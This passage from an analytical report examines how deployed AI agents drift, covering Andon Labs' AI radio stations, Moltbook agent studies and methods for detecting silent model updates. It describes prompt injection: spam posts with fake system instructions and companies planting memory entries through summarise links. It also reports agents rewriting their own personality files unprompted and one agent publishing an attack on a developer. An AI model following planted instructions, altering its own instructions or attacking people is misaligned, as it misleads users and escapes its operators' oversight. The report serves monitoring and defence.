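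This number should be low for a varied host once the operator removes fixed items such as the station's name. It would have approached 1 for Gemini in February, and Grok's weather report would have raised it too. It would have risen much less for Claude, whose commentary kept returning to one theme in different words. To detect this repetition, the operator would need to count topics or political names.

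Four weeks into the 84 days of Gemini's template, a rolling reference would have contained almost nothing else, so the remaining eight weeks would have looked normal. The alarm would have gone off again when the template disappeared, even though the station had improved.

The other stations show why a baseline should include how much an agent says as well as what it says. Someone who sampled only Grok's spoken passages in May would have recorded an improvement, even though the agent had almost stopped speaking. GPT's shorter broadcasts would distort a count of how many broadcasts contain a given word. A word that occurs once in every 1,400 characters would appear in about half of its 700-character broadcasts, but in only about one in 14 broadcasts of 100 characters. The share of broadcasts containing the word would fall by 86% even if GPT kept using it at the same rate. Daily totals, such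 as those for "eternal", rise whenever an agent talks more. Counting uses per thousand words would fix both measures.

Claude's January broadcasts are the hardest to judge. Any count of political words would have flagged them within days, but a human news station would also have talked much more about Minneapolis that month. Word counts can't determine how much coverage a killing deserves or where reporting becomes campaigning. An operator who had written "report the news, don't tell listeners or officials what to do" before launch could at least have identified the appeal to federal agents as a violation. The Claude agent's instructions contained no such limit and included developing a personality.

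GPT's broadcasts were restrained during the same months, which suggests that the news did not make every agent change this way. This comparison resembles Sharif's use of peer groups, but the stations ran on different models, and GPT did not have web search from the start.

### One run of each station

Andon Labs ran one agent per model family, so the study can't separate what is typical of Claude or Gemini from what happened in this particular run. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *We let AIs run radio stations* objected that the results "could all be random noise", with each station following its own random path through topics. The objection is right about the personalities but much less convincing about whether the stations changed at all, since chance variation around a steady rate doesn't multiply a word's use by 300. Andon Labs calls Claude's fixation on this event "probably arbitrary"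 and expects that a different news cycle would have radicalised the agent around another cause. Running ten copies of the Claude station, all started on the same day, could have tested that.

Andon Labs also didn't run a control station with a fixed model, fixed tools and a memory emptied every night. Without one, it's difficult to tell how much of Gemini's repetition came from its own past broadcasts and how much would occur in any model asked for commentary hundreds of times a day.

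Andon Labs appears to have chosen which words to track after seeing what the agents did. Searching thousands of words for the one that rose most will always turn up a large increase. The increases reported here are too large to dismiss for that reason, but they don't allow a fair comparison between stations because Andon Labs tracked a different word for each. The repetition measure, chosen in advance and applied to all four stations, would allow a fair comparison.

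Vocabulary diversity, a common measure, also needs careful interpretation. The Decoder reports that GPT scored 35%, well above the other stations. This score is a type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and it falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat. A station that uses 7,000 different words in 20,000 scores 35%. If it speaks another 20,000 words and adds 2,000 new ones, its score drops to 22.5%, although its vocabulary has grown. GPT's broadcasts became very short, so its lead may be partly due to how little it said. Comparing equal-sized samples from each station would show how much of the lead is due to length.

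The 84 days don't show how long a company would typically overlook such a fault. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, posting as lukaspetersson, explained that the aim was to evaluate which model runs a station best, not to make good radio. A broken station was a result to record, so the company had a reason to leave it on air. An ordinary broadcaster would probably have stepped in sooner, if someone was listening.

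Thousands of listeners arrived after the public launch in May, and some tried to manipulate the agents. Shimabukuro reports that they persuaded Gemini to change languages and, once, to play a Nazi marching song, for which it apologised. Andon Labs had also moved the stations to the more capable software it uses for its shop and café, and it later paused Grok's station because the broadcasts had deteriorated so badly. The models, software and audience all changed within a few weeks, so comparing the summer's broadcasts with the winter's could show that the stations had changed but would be unlikely to show why.

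## Posts by large populations of agents on Moltbook

The radio experiment followed only four agents. Moltbook makes it possible to compare thousands, though outsiders cannot see how each one works. It is a website modelled on the discussion forum Reddit, where AI agents write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down. It opened on 27 January 2026. By 6 October, the dataset in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) contained 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents.

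The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, and a scheduler called the heartbeat starts the agent at intervals to visit the site. Every post has an author and a date, so researchers can compare an agent's posts with its earlier ones even though nobody recorded a baseline at the start. They can detect a change in an agent much more easily than they can explain it, because the archive doesn't include the agents' private instructions, memories or model versions.

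### Early posts against late posts

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, made this comparison for agents with at least 10 posts. They put each agent's posts in order of time, split them into two equal halves and averaged the embeddings in each half. The agent's drift is the cosine distance between the two averages:

$$D=1-\cos(\bar v_{\text{early}},\,\bar v_{\text{late}})$$

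A score of 0 means the averages point in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that drift was generally modest and that agents with more posts drifted less. They also compared each agent's movement with the average movement of all the agents and found almost no common direction. Agents were as likely to move away from the site's average post as towards it.

Li and colleagues suggest that highly active agents settle on a consistent persona early, but they acknowledge that small samples may make less active agents look more variable. This effect could be very large. If an agent never changes and its posts have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.3, chance alone would give it a drift score of about 0.3 with 10 posts, but only about 0.005 with 1,000. Li and colleagues do not report a comparison with shuffled posts, which would show how much of the difference in drift scores is due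 to chance.

Chance could also help explain the lack of a common direction, because random errors point in all directions and can hide a small shared movement. A shared shift towards promotion would be especially easy to miss, since even tripling the share of promotional posts barely moves an average embedding.

The study also covered a short period. The paper is dated 19 February, so no agent could have had much more than three weeks of posts, and if an agent wrote its 10 posts in one afternoon, the study compared posts written only a few hours apart. The study is decent evidence against large, rapid changes of subject among busy agents, but it can't show what an agent does over a year.

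### Whether agents follow upvotes

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents write more of what other agents like. They divided each agent's history into consecutive windows of, for example, 10 posts. In each window they picked out the 30% of posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the 30% with the lowest, and averaged the embeddings of each group. They then measured whether the next window was closer to the successful posts and further from the unsuccessful ones:

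$$NP=\big[d(\text{next},\text{low})-d(\text{current},\text{low})\big]-\big[d(\text{next},\text{high})-d(\text{current},\text{high})\big]$$

Here *d* is cosine distance. Suppose the current window's average is 0.20 from both its low-scoring and its high-scoring posts. If the next window's average is 0.35 from the low-scoring posts and 0.25 from the high-scoring ones, NP is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and the agent has moved in the direction of approval. If the next window's average is 0.30 from both, NP is 0. NP subtracts one change in distance from the other because both groups belong to the current window, so the next window will usually be further from both even if votes have no effect.

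As a control, Li and colleagues shuffled the scores within each window and repeated the calculation. This broke the link between each post and its votes but kept the posts in the same order. The real results were centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones. The same was true when they replaced embeddings with counts of short word sequences, which are more sensitive to style. Agents' later posts also didn't become more similar to the posts they had commented on.

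This test is well designed, but the agents may not have known how their posts had done. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. Until about 1 March, the checklist Moltbook gives agents to follow on each visit didn't include checking their own posts for replies. The study also found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so in many windows the difference between a "successful" and an "unsuccessful" post may have been a single vote.

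The result therefore doesn't show that the posting agent would ignore its audience if the organisation gave it its most-liked posts as examples.

### Claims that agents seek approval

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that agreeable posts attract upvotes and that agents then drift further towards seeking approval, in a self-reinforcing loop. They make this argument in their discussion section, and their main analyses don't compare any agent with its own past. They measured the tone of the whole feed over 12 days and classed 66.6% of posts as neutral and 19.5% as positive. These results are equally consistent with agents becoming agreeable on Moltbook and with their models being agreeable from the start. Brach and colleagues attribute the tone to the models' training.

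The disagreement with *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Brach and colleagues cite for persona drift, is more serious. *MoltNet* examined 9,214 agents with at least three posts and a profile description of at least 50 characters. For each agent, it measured how closely the posts before and after the agent's most upvoted post resembled the profile. The posts of 71.0% of the agents resembled the profile less afterwards, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues interpret this as drift caused by social rewards.

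| Study | Period in 2026 | What it compared | Control | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No later than 19 February | Each window of posts with high- and low-scoring posts in the window before | Shuffled scores | No movement towards approval |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | Posts before and after the most upvoted one with the agent's profile | None reported for this test | 71.0% of agents moved away from their profile |
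| Brach and colleagues | 27 January to 7 February | Tone of different communities | Not a test of change within agents | A mostly neutral, mildly positive feed |

The two measured results can both be true, since an agent can move away from its profile without moving towards the posts that earned upvotes. They conflict only over the cause, and on that question the test by Li and colleagues is stronger because it has a control.

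Time alone might explain the result in *MoltNet*. Feng and colleagues found that agents active for at least a week became less like their profiles day by day, with the running average similarity falling from 0.509 to 0.476. New agents often start by introducing themselves, and an introduction naturally resembles a profile, so almost any later dividing line would show a decline. Repeating the calculation with a random post from each agent as the dividing line would show how much of the fall is related to upvotes.

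Feng and colleagues also conclude that agents post more after a success, because the most popular agents wrote up to about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one. But this percentage measures how early the most upvoted post came, not how fast the agent was posting. If an agent posts once a day for 10 days and its most upvoted post comes on day 4, it will have written 60% of its posts afterwards without speeding up.

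### Promotion and spam over time

The early studies give very different figures for promotion because they counted different things. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tracked promotional posts over the first two weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts and comments into nine topics, one of which covers showing off projects, making announcements and recruiting. Feng and colleagues searched for commands that create ("mint") units of a cryptocurrency-style token.

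| Study | Period in 2026 | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning Li | 27 to 28 January | Promotional posts | 13% |
| Ning Li | 31 January | Promotional posts | 21% |
| Ning Li | From 3 February | Promotional posts | 28% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | Posts and comments on the promotion topic | 16.9% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | Posts with a minting command | 57.2% |

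The rule in the sample record would score a minting command as 0 because it doesn't ask readers to buy, join or sign up. The promotion topic includes announcements that the rule would also exclude. Only Ning Li's three figures form a series, and they are doubtful because the paper contradicts itself about the labelling. One passage describes a language model that labelled every post, while another gives the coverage of such labels as zero and describes keyword matching instead.

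The collections of posts don't agree either. Feng and colleagues count 356,389 minting posts on 9 February alone, but Ning Li describes 226,938 posts as the complete public record up to 10 February. The two collections can't both be complete and correctly dated, so a sharp change in a category's daily share may come from how researchers collected the posts.

Spam could change the feed within minutes. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies two campaigns on 31 January that together produced 7,179 of the 228,684 posts in its sample. The first offered "Karma for Karma" (karma is the site's name for an agent's accumulated votes) and published 4,999 posts in one minute. The second greeted readers with "Hello all! happy to be here" and hid fake system instructions in its posts to make other agents upvote or follow the sender. Both campaigns came from the same two accounts, probably run by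 one person. They sought votes rather than sales, so whether a count of promotional posts includes them depends on how it defines promotion.

Comments had the same problem. Ning Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, and that they posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February.

The site's owners also changed its rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the rules to compare the weeks before and after each change. They tracked cryptocurrency posts in m/general, the community with 63.4% of all posts.

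| Change to the rules | Cryptocurrency share before | Cryptocurrency share after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February: ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | 40.5% | 35.7% |
| 25 February: a maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following other agents | 15.1% | 53.1% |
| About 1 March: a new checklist that discourages posting just because time has passed | 55.2% | 48.4% |

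After the ban, cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. Their share hardly changed at first because other posts also fell sharply. The figures imply that the community's total fell from about 59,000 posts a day to about 12,000. An operator who tracked only the share would have thought the ban had nearly failed, but the count alone overstates its effect.

The rebound after 25 February is harder to explain because two rules changed at the same time and posts across the site rose by 160%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents got around the puzzle or took advantage of the looser rules on following, but they didn't test either explanation separately.

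These changes reached the agents through files on Moltbook's server, which the agents regularly downloaded and followed. An owner who kept hashes only of the files on their own computer would have seen no change on 14 February, even though the agent's instructions had changed. The posting agent's record should therefore include dated copies of any instructions it fetches from elsewhere.

De Marzo and colleagues, who have the longest record, don't report a promotional share, but they do show how concentrated spam remained over eight months. They flagged posts whose comments were mostly duplicates or came from very few authors. The flagged posts made up 0.8% of all posts but held about half of all stored comments. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. By October the site was receiving roughly 10,000 posts a day, and only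 a few tens of new agents were becoming active.

### A changed feed or changed agents

Because so many accounts arrive and leave, the feed can become more promotional even if no agent changes. Suppose 100 agents each write 10 posts a week, and 40 of the 1,000 posts are promotional. The table shows three ways the feed's promotional share could rise from 4% to 20%.

| What happens | Promotional posts | All posts | Share of the feed | Share among agents present in both weeks |
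|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 spam accounts join and write 20 promotional posts each | 240 | 1,200 | 20% | 4% before, 4% after |
| 80 agents that never promote anything leave | 40 | 200 | 20% | 20% before, 20% after |
| The original agents become more promotional | 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 4% before, 20% after |

Only the last case is drift within agents. In general, the feed's promotional share is a weighted average,

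$$P_t=\sum_a w_{a,t}\,p_{a,t}$$

where *w* is an agent's share of all posts in period *t* and *p* is the promotional share of that agent's own posts. New accounts, departures and changes in how often agents post all affect *w*. Drift affects *p*. The feed's total can't separate the two, and neither can measurements of its average meaning, such as those Kopteva made over two months.

Ning Li's clearest comparison probably shows a change in *w*. A security breach forced Moltbook offline around the start of February, and the restart cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Promotional posts rose from 20.1% of all posts before the breach to 28.0% afterwards. Li attributes the rise to owners with something to sell being the keenest to reconnect. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same agents before and after the breach.

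None of these studies tracks the promotional share of individual agents. The archive would allow it, but most agents wrote too little for their posts to be informative on their own. *MoltNet* reports an average of 7.0 posts per agent. If an agent's promotional share stays at 5%, the difference in observed share between 10 early posts and 10 late ones has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

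Averaging the differences across agents would solve much of this problem. With 5,000 such agents, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.14 points if the posts are independent. Researchers could then detect an average rise of half a point, which is far too small to detect in a single agent. They would still have to separate drift from changes to the site's rules, which affected many agents at once. They would also have to look at the spread as well as the average, since some agents may become more promotional and others less.

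Agents that leave would also limit the comparison. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, and 92.7% of them had stopped posting and commenting before the last two days of the 40-day record. A study of drift over eight months would cover only the few that stayed. If owners tend to switch off agents that start behaving strangely, the remaining agents will look more stable than agents in general.

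### Human influence on the accounts

A person may also cause a change in an agent's posts. Ning Li tried to detect human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas one that a person tells to post will do so at irregular times. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 12 and 6 hours have the same mean but give a value above 1.

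Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9% fell in between. The percentages cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of 55,932 that posted in the first two weeks.

These figures are poor estimates of how many agents acted on their own. An agent can be irregular without any human help, because it decides on each visit whether to post. If it posts on a random fraction *q* of evenly spaced visits, the coefficient of variation is

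$$\text{CoV}=\sqrt{1-q}$$

An agent that posts on half its visits scores about 0.7 and counts as mixed. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that on 5 February the site changed its instructions for agents from checking in every few hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that followed the new instructions could have become irregular for that reason alone.

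The shutdown causes a bigger problem because the method, as Li describes it, removes gaps of less than a second but not the long gap while the site was offline. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 48-hour gap, would have a coefficient of variation of 1.1 and so would count as human-influenced.

The same gap may explain Li's main evidence for the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that people brought their agents back first. But any agent that posted before the shutdown and returned quickly would have the long gap in its history, whoever controlled it. When Li looked only at 3 to 6 February, after the restart, 47.9% of agents counted as autonomous, as one would expect without the gap.

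Irregular posting can be a sign of automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined all the posts and comments of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study. Ninety-nine acted irregularly, in bursts far too fast for a person, often with less than a second between actions.

The evidence that people could influence the accounts is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. De Marzo and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. The breach also showed that outsiders could post as any agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly every linked X account controlled just one agent, which is consistent with Wiz's finding because one person can open many X accounts. Most of the linked accounts had no description and a default picture.

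A change in an agent's output is still drift if a human caused it. If an owner tells an agent to advertise a token every day from March, its output has drifted and its readers see more advertising, but this isn't evidence that agents become promotional on their own. Neither Li, Li and Zhou nor Feng and colleagues separated agents by human involvement when they measured change. Owners could have caused some of the measured drift by giving new instructions, and hidden other drift by correcting agents whose posts had begun to change.

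Repeating the early–late comparison on agents with regular rhythms would help only a little, because an owner can rewrite SOUL.md without changing the schedule. An agent that posts every four hours would continue to do so with a different personality, and timing analysis like that in *Moltbook Illusion* would not detect the change. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents as resistant to social feedback but highly sensitive to edits of this file, and notes that some agents have permission to edit it themselves. Finding out whether an owner, the agent or neither had changed the instructions would require dated copies of the file, which Moltbook's public archive doesn't contain.

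## Audits and reports of changes to an agent's model and memory

An operator can keep dated copies of an agent's files, which Moltbook's archive lacks. But most operators rent the model from a provider and can't copy it, and they don't write everything that ends up in the agent's memory. The model and the memory can both change without anyone telling the operator.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

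Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the test that drew the most attention, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

The test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers could not show that the model had got worse at mathematics, because every number in it was prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a second test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The model's usual guess had reversed, which looks like a collapse in accuracy when every number tested is prime.

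Chen and colleagues revised their paper in response on 1 August, according to a later reply to a reader from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. On 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the March version must have done more than guess. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it also got about 70% of the composites right (2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4). The disagreement probably arose because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in a range, many of which are even or end in 5, while the newsletter used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. The June version did worse than the March version, but by much less than the first figures suggested.

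The programming test also mixed two changes, because GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following an instruction about format. The share of its answers that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code when the prompt had asked for code only. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed the tests was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version.

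The opinion survey is closest to the posting agent's work. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 questions in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its answers changed. That rate is several times the noise floor of 2.8% to 7.0%, so it is convincing evidence of a real change.

### What providers disclose

The ChatGPT versions had dates in their names, so operators could have known which one they were using. Many operators instead use a general name, and the provider decides which version it refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of the versions their general names currently referred to. DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times, so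 the name alone doesn't identify the version in a baseline record.

None of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering requests was the one tested in the provider's safety evaluations. Providers can also change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the routing of requests without changing the model's weights. Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their results don't show how often undisclosed changes happen.

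### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Someone has to keep testing the models to find out whether they have changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to do this. Before a language model produces a token (a word or word piece), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. Even a small change to the model's weights usually shifts these numbers, whether or not the answer changes.

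The method has five steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Repeat the request, because the numbers fluctuate with the load on the servers and the hardware.
4. Average each token's log probability over an earlier set of requests and over a later one.
5. Calculate how far apart the two sets of averages are.

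The distance is

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{early}}-\bar a_i^{\,\text{late}}\right|$$

where *n* is the number of different tokens observed and the *a*s are their average log probabilities. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 in the early set and −0.7, −1.4 and −3.5 in the late one. Then *S* is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.3. Shuffling the responses, as with embeddings, shows whether chance could explain that distance.

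Chauvin and colleagues first tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of further training. Its AUC, the measure used earlier for anchor texts, was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for scoring answers to 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing samples of longer text. The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error. At GPT-4.1's prices, however, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with longer text and $332 with algebra questions.

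They then monitored 189 endpoints hourly over more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Monitoring started late or ended early for some, so the average endpoint was monitored for only about 12 weeks. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes involved models whose weights anyone can download, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

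Providers confirmed none of the specific changes that Chauvin and colleagues asked about. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 alarms therefore cannot be treated as known updates.

Random fluctuation is still an unlikely explanation for most of the counted changes, because *S* had to be above 1.0, which corresponds to probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7, and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Smaller changes probably went uncounted. The monitor compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, so it could also have missed a long series of small adjustments.

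The main practical limit is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them.

### Near-ties between two tokens

A newer method needs only the model's text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for inputs that leave a model almost exactly undecided between two next tokens. If the model's scores for the two are *z*₁ and *z*₂, and *T* is the temperature, the probability of the first is

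$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}}$$

When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time at any temperature. If an update then raises *z*₁ by 0.05, the first token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 51%, and detecting the change would take thousands of requests. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 99%, and a handful of requests would be enough.

To find such inputs, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced different answers. They recorded 50 answers to each as a fixed reference, then collected three new answers a day for each of up to five prompts. When two answers to a prompt are equally likely, three responses will be identical a quarter of the time by chance, so the researchers counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

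Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. The entry, dated 29 January, said the company was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. An operator who didn't read the changelog could have kept requesting the old model without knowing that the answers came from the new one.

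Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint. But the method does not work on every endpoint. In a separate search of 131, the researchers found usable prompts for 78%.

### A changed model and changed content

Neither method shows how an update affects an agent's posts. One of the 37 alarms probably came from a superficial change in how the model's software turned tokens into text, since the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. New server hardware could also set off an alarm. The posting agent's promotional share might stay at 5% after either change.

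Content can also drift while the model stays the same, as it did when Gemini's catchphrase spread on the radio station. Sending the letter "x" to the provider would not have detected that drift, because the request contains none of the agent's instructions, memory or news. When either method raises an alarm, the operator should run the probe set early. In the sample record, 48 of the 800 answers at launch were promotional. If the count after the alarm is 51, the update has made no detectable difference to promotion. If it is 90, the operator has found a problem before it shows up in months of posts.

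*AgentProv* (2026) describes a test closer to an agent's work, which compares the tools a model chooses in set situations with the choices of a trusted copy. Small changes to a prompt easily alter the wording of answers but rarely alter the choice of tool, so the test can identify a substituted model even when the provider has added its own instructions. The paper cites an earlier audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints because their answers didn't match the expected distribution. For the posting agent, though, a test of tool choices would miss the change that matters most, because the agent would call the same publishing tool for an explanation and for a discount offer.

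### Instructions planted in memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant lasting instructions in the memory of other people's AI assistants. When a reader clicked to have an assistant summarise a page, the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. Some requests contained complete marketing copy.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 distinct examples from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. This is good evidence that ordinary companies attempt this kind of promotion. Microsoft calls it a growing trend, but a count from a single period can't show growth.

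The report doesn't measure the effect on answers, and it gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or how often a stored instruction changed a recommendation. It illustrates the technique with a fictional website that then appears among an assistant's saved memories, and its story of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is hypothetical. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own Copilot.

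In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials. Hagar kept the search results fixed and varied only the model and the memory. When the memory included a preference for a publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources in an answer.

Some memories had effects that would be hard to predict from reading them as instructions. One recorded that the user distrusted mainstream media. It contained no instruction to use any particular source, but it increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, with large differences between models.

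Hagar placed the memories directly in the agent's context, so the experiment shows how a stored preference can affect the agent, but not how often attempts to plant one succeed. It also measured citations, not recommendations to buy. An assistant that favours a publisher at its user's request is working as intended, whereas the fault in Microsoft's cases is that a company wrote the preference without the user's knowledge.

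The posting agent could pick up similar entries from the pages it reads, if its software lets it save notes from them. One entry that praises a training company might cause a small, sudden rise in mentions of that company. If the agent saved a new entry every few weeks, each praising a different company, the combined rise in mentions would look like gradual drift. The labelling rule would miss posts that only call a company trustworthy, so the operator would also need to count the names of outside companies.

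### An agent that edited its own personality file

An agent may also write to its own files. Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month* describes an agent, Hazel, that began hashing its configuration files at the start of each session. The hashes showed 14 edits to its personality file, SOUL.md, in 30 days. Its owner had made two, and Hazel had made the other 12 without being asked. Each edit was too small to cause concern.

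This anecdote is unverified. The article's source is a Moltbook post by the account Hazel_OC, which the article quotes without reproducing the files or hashes. The article acknowledges that no outside party has validated the comparison. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that it can be impossible to tell whether an agent or a person was behind a given Moltbook post.

A second account of the same agent, M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), gives different numbers. This case report, dated 10 March, counts 23 edits in four weeks and attributes 11 to upvotes, five to security problems, four to the owner's requests and three to the agent's own initiative. In one example, "Be helpful and accurate" became "Have opinions" after an opinionated post scored three times the agent's average. The two accounts may cover different weeks, but if they cover the same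 ones, at least one count is wrong.

M-CARE considers the evidence unusually strong because a version history records what changed and when. The history itself would be strong evidence, but the report relies on the agent's description of it, and the agent also decided which edits were due to upvotes. The claim that upvotes led to edits conflicts with the finding by Li, Li and Zhou that Moltbook agents generally didn't move towards approval. One agent could be an exception, particularly if it can see its scores and rewrite its instructions, but this account is too weak to show that.

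In a better-documented case, the lack of such a history left it unclear who had written parts of an agent's personality file. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its code. Its anonymous operator later came forward and shared the file, which the developer reproduced in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator did not know when either had been added or changed. The standard version of the file invites the agent to update it, so the agent could have written them. The developer thought the truth probably lay somewhere between the operator writing a combative file and the agent editing it into one.

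Dated copies of the file would have shown when the lines appeared, and a log of who wrote to it might have shown who added them. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so an investigator would have needed the dates of those switches too. Hazel's check, if it happened as described, was not independent, because the agent that ran it was also making the edits.

### What a comparison of files can reveal

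The table sorts the changes by whether an operator could find them in dated copies of the agent's files.

| Change | Visible in the files? | Where its effect can be measured |
|---|---|---|
| A person or the agent edits the instructions or personality file | Yes | Probes and live posts |
| A company plants an entry in memory | Yes, if someone reads the new entries | Probes with current memory; counts of company names |
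| The agent's own posts accumulate in memory | Yes, but every addition looks routine | Probes with current memory; promotional share |
| The provider replaces the model under the same name | No | Log probabilities or near-ties for the change; probes for the content |
| The provider changes hidden instructions, filters or routing | No | Probes, and sometimes the tests for model changes |
| The news feed carries more vendor announcements | Only if the agent saves them | Live posts |

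If a provider stores the memory, the operator may have no file to hash. Many assistants let users view their saved memories, so the operator can copy the list each week and read any new entries.

Even a complete comparison of files can't show how much an edit matters. Correcting a comma changes a file's hash as completely as adding an instruction to promote a course in every post. An agent's behaviour can also change when its files don't, because a new model may follow the same instruction differently. "Mention the autumn course where it fits" might lead to two mentions a week under one model and ten under its replacement.
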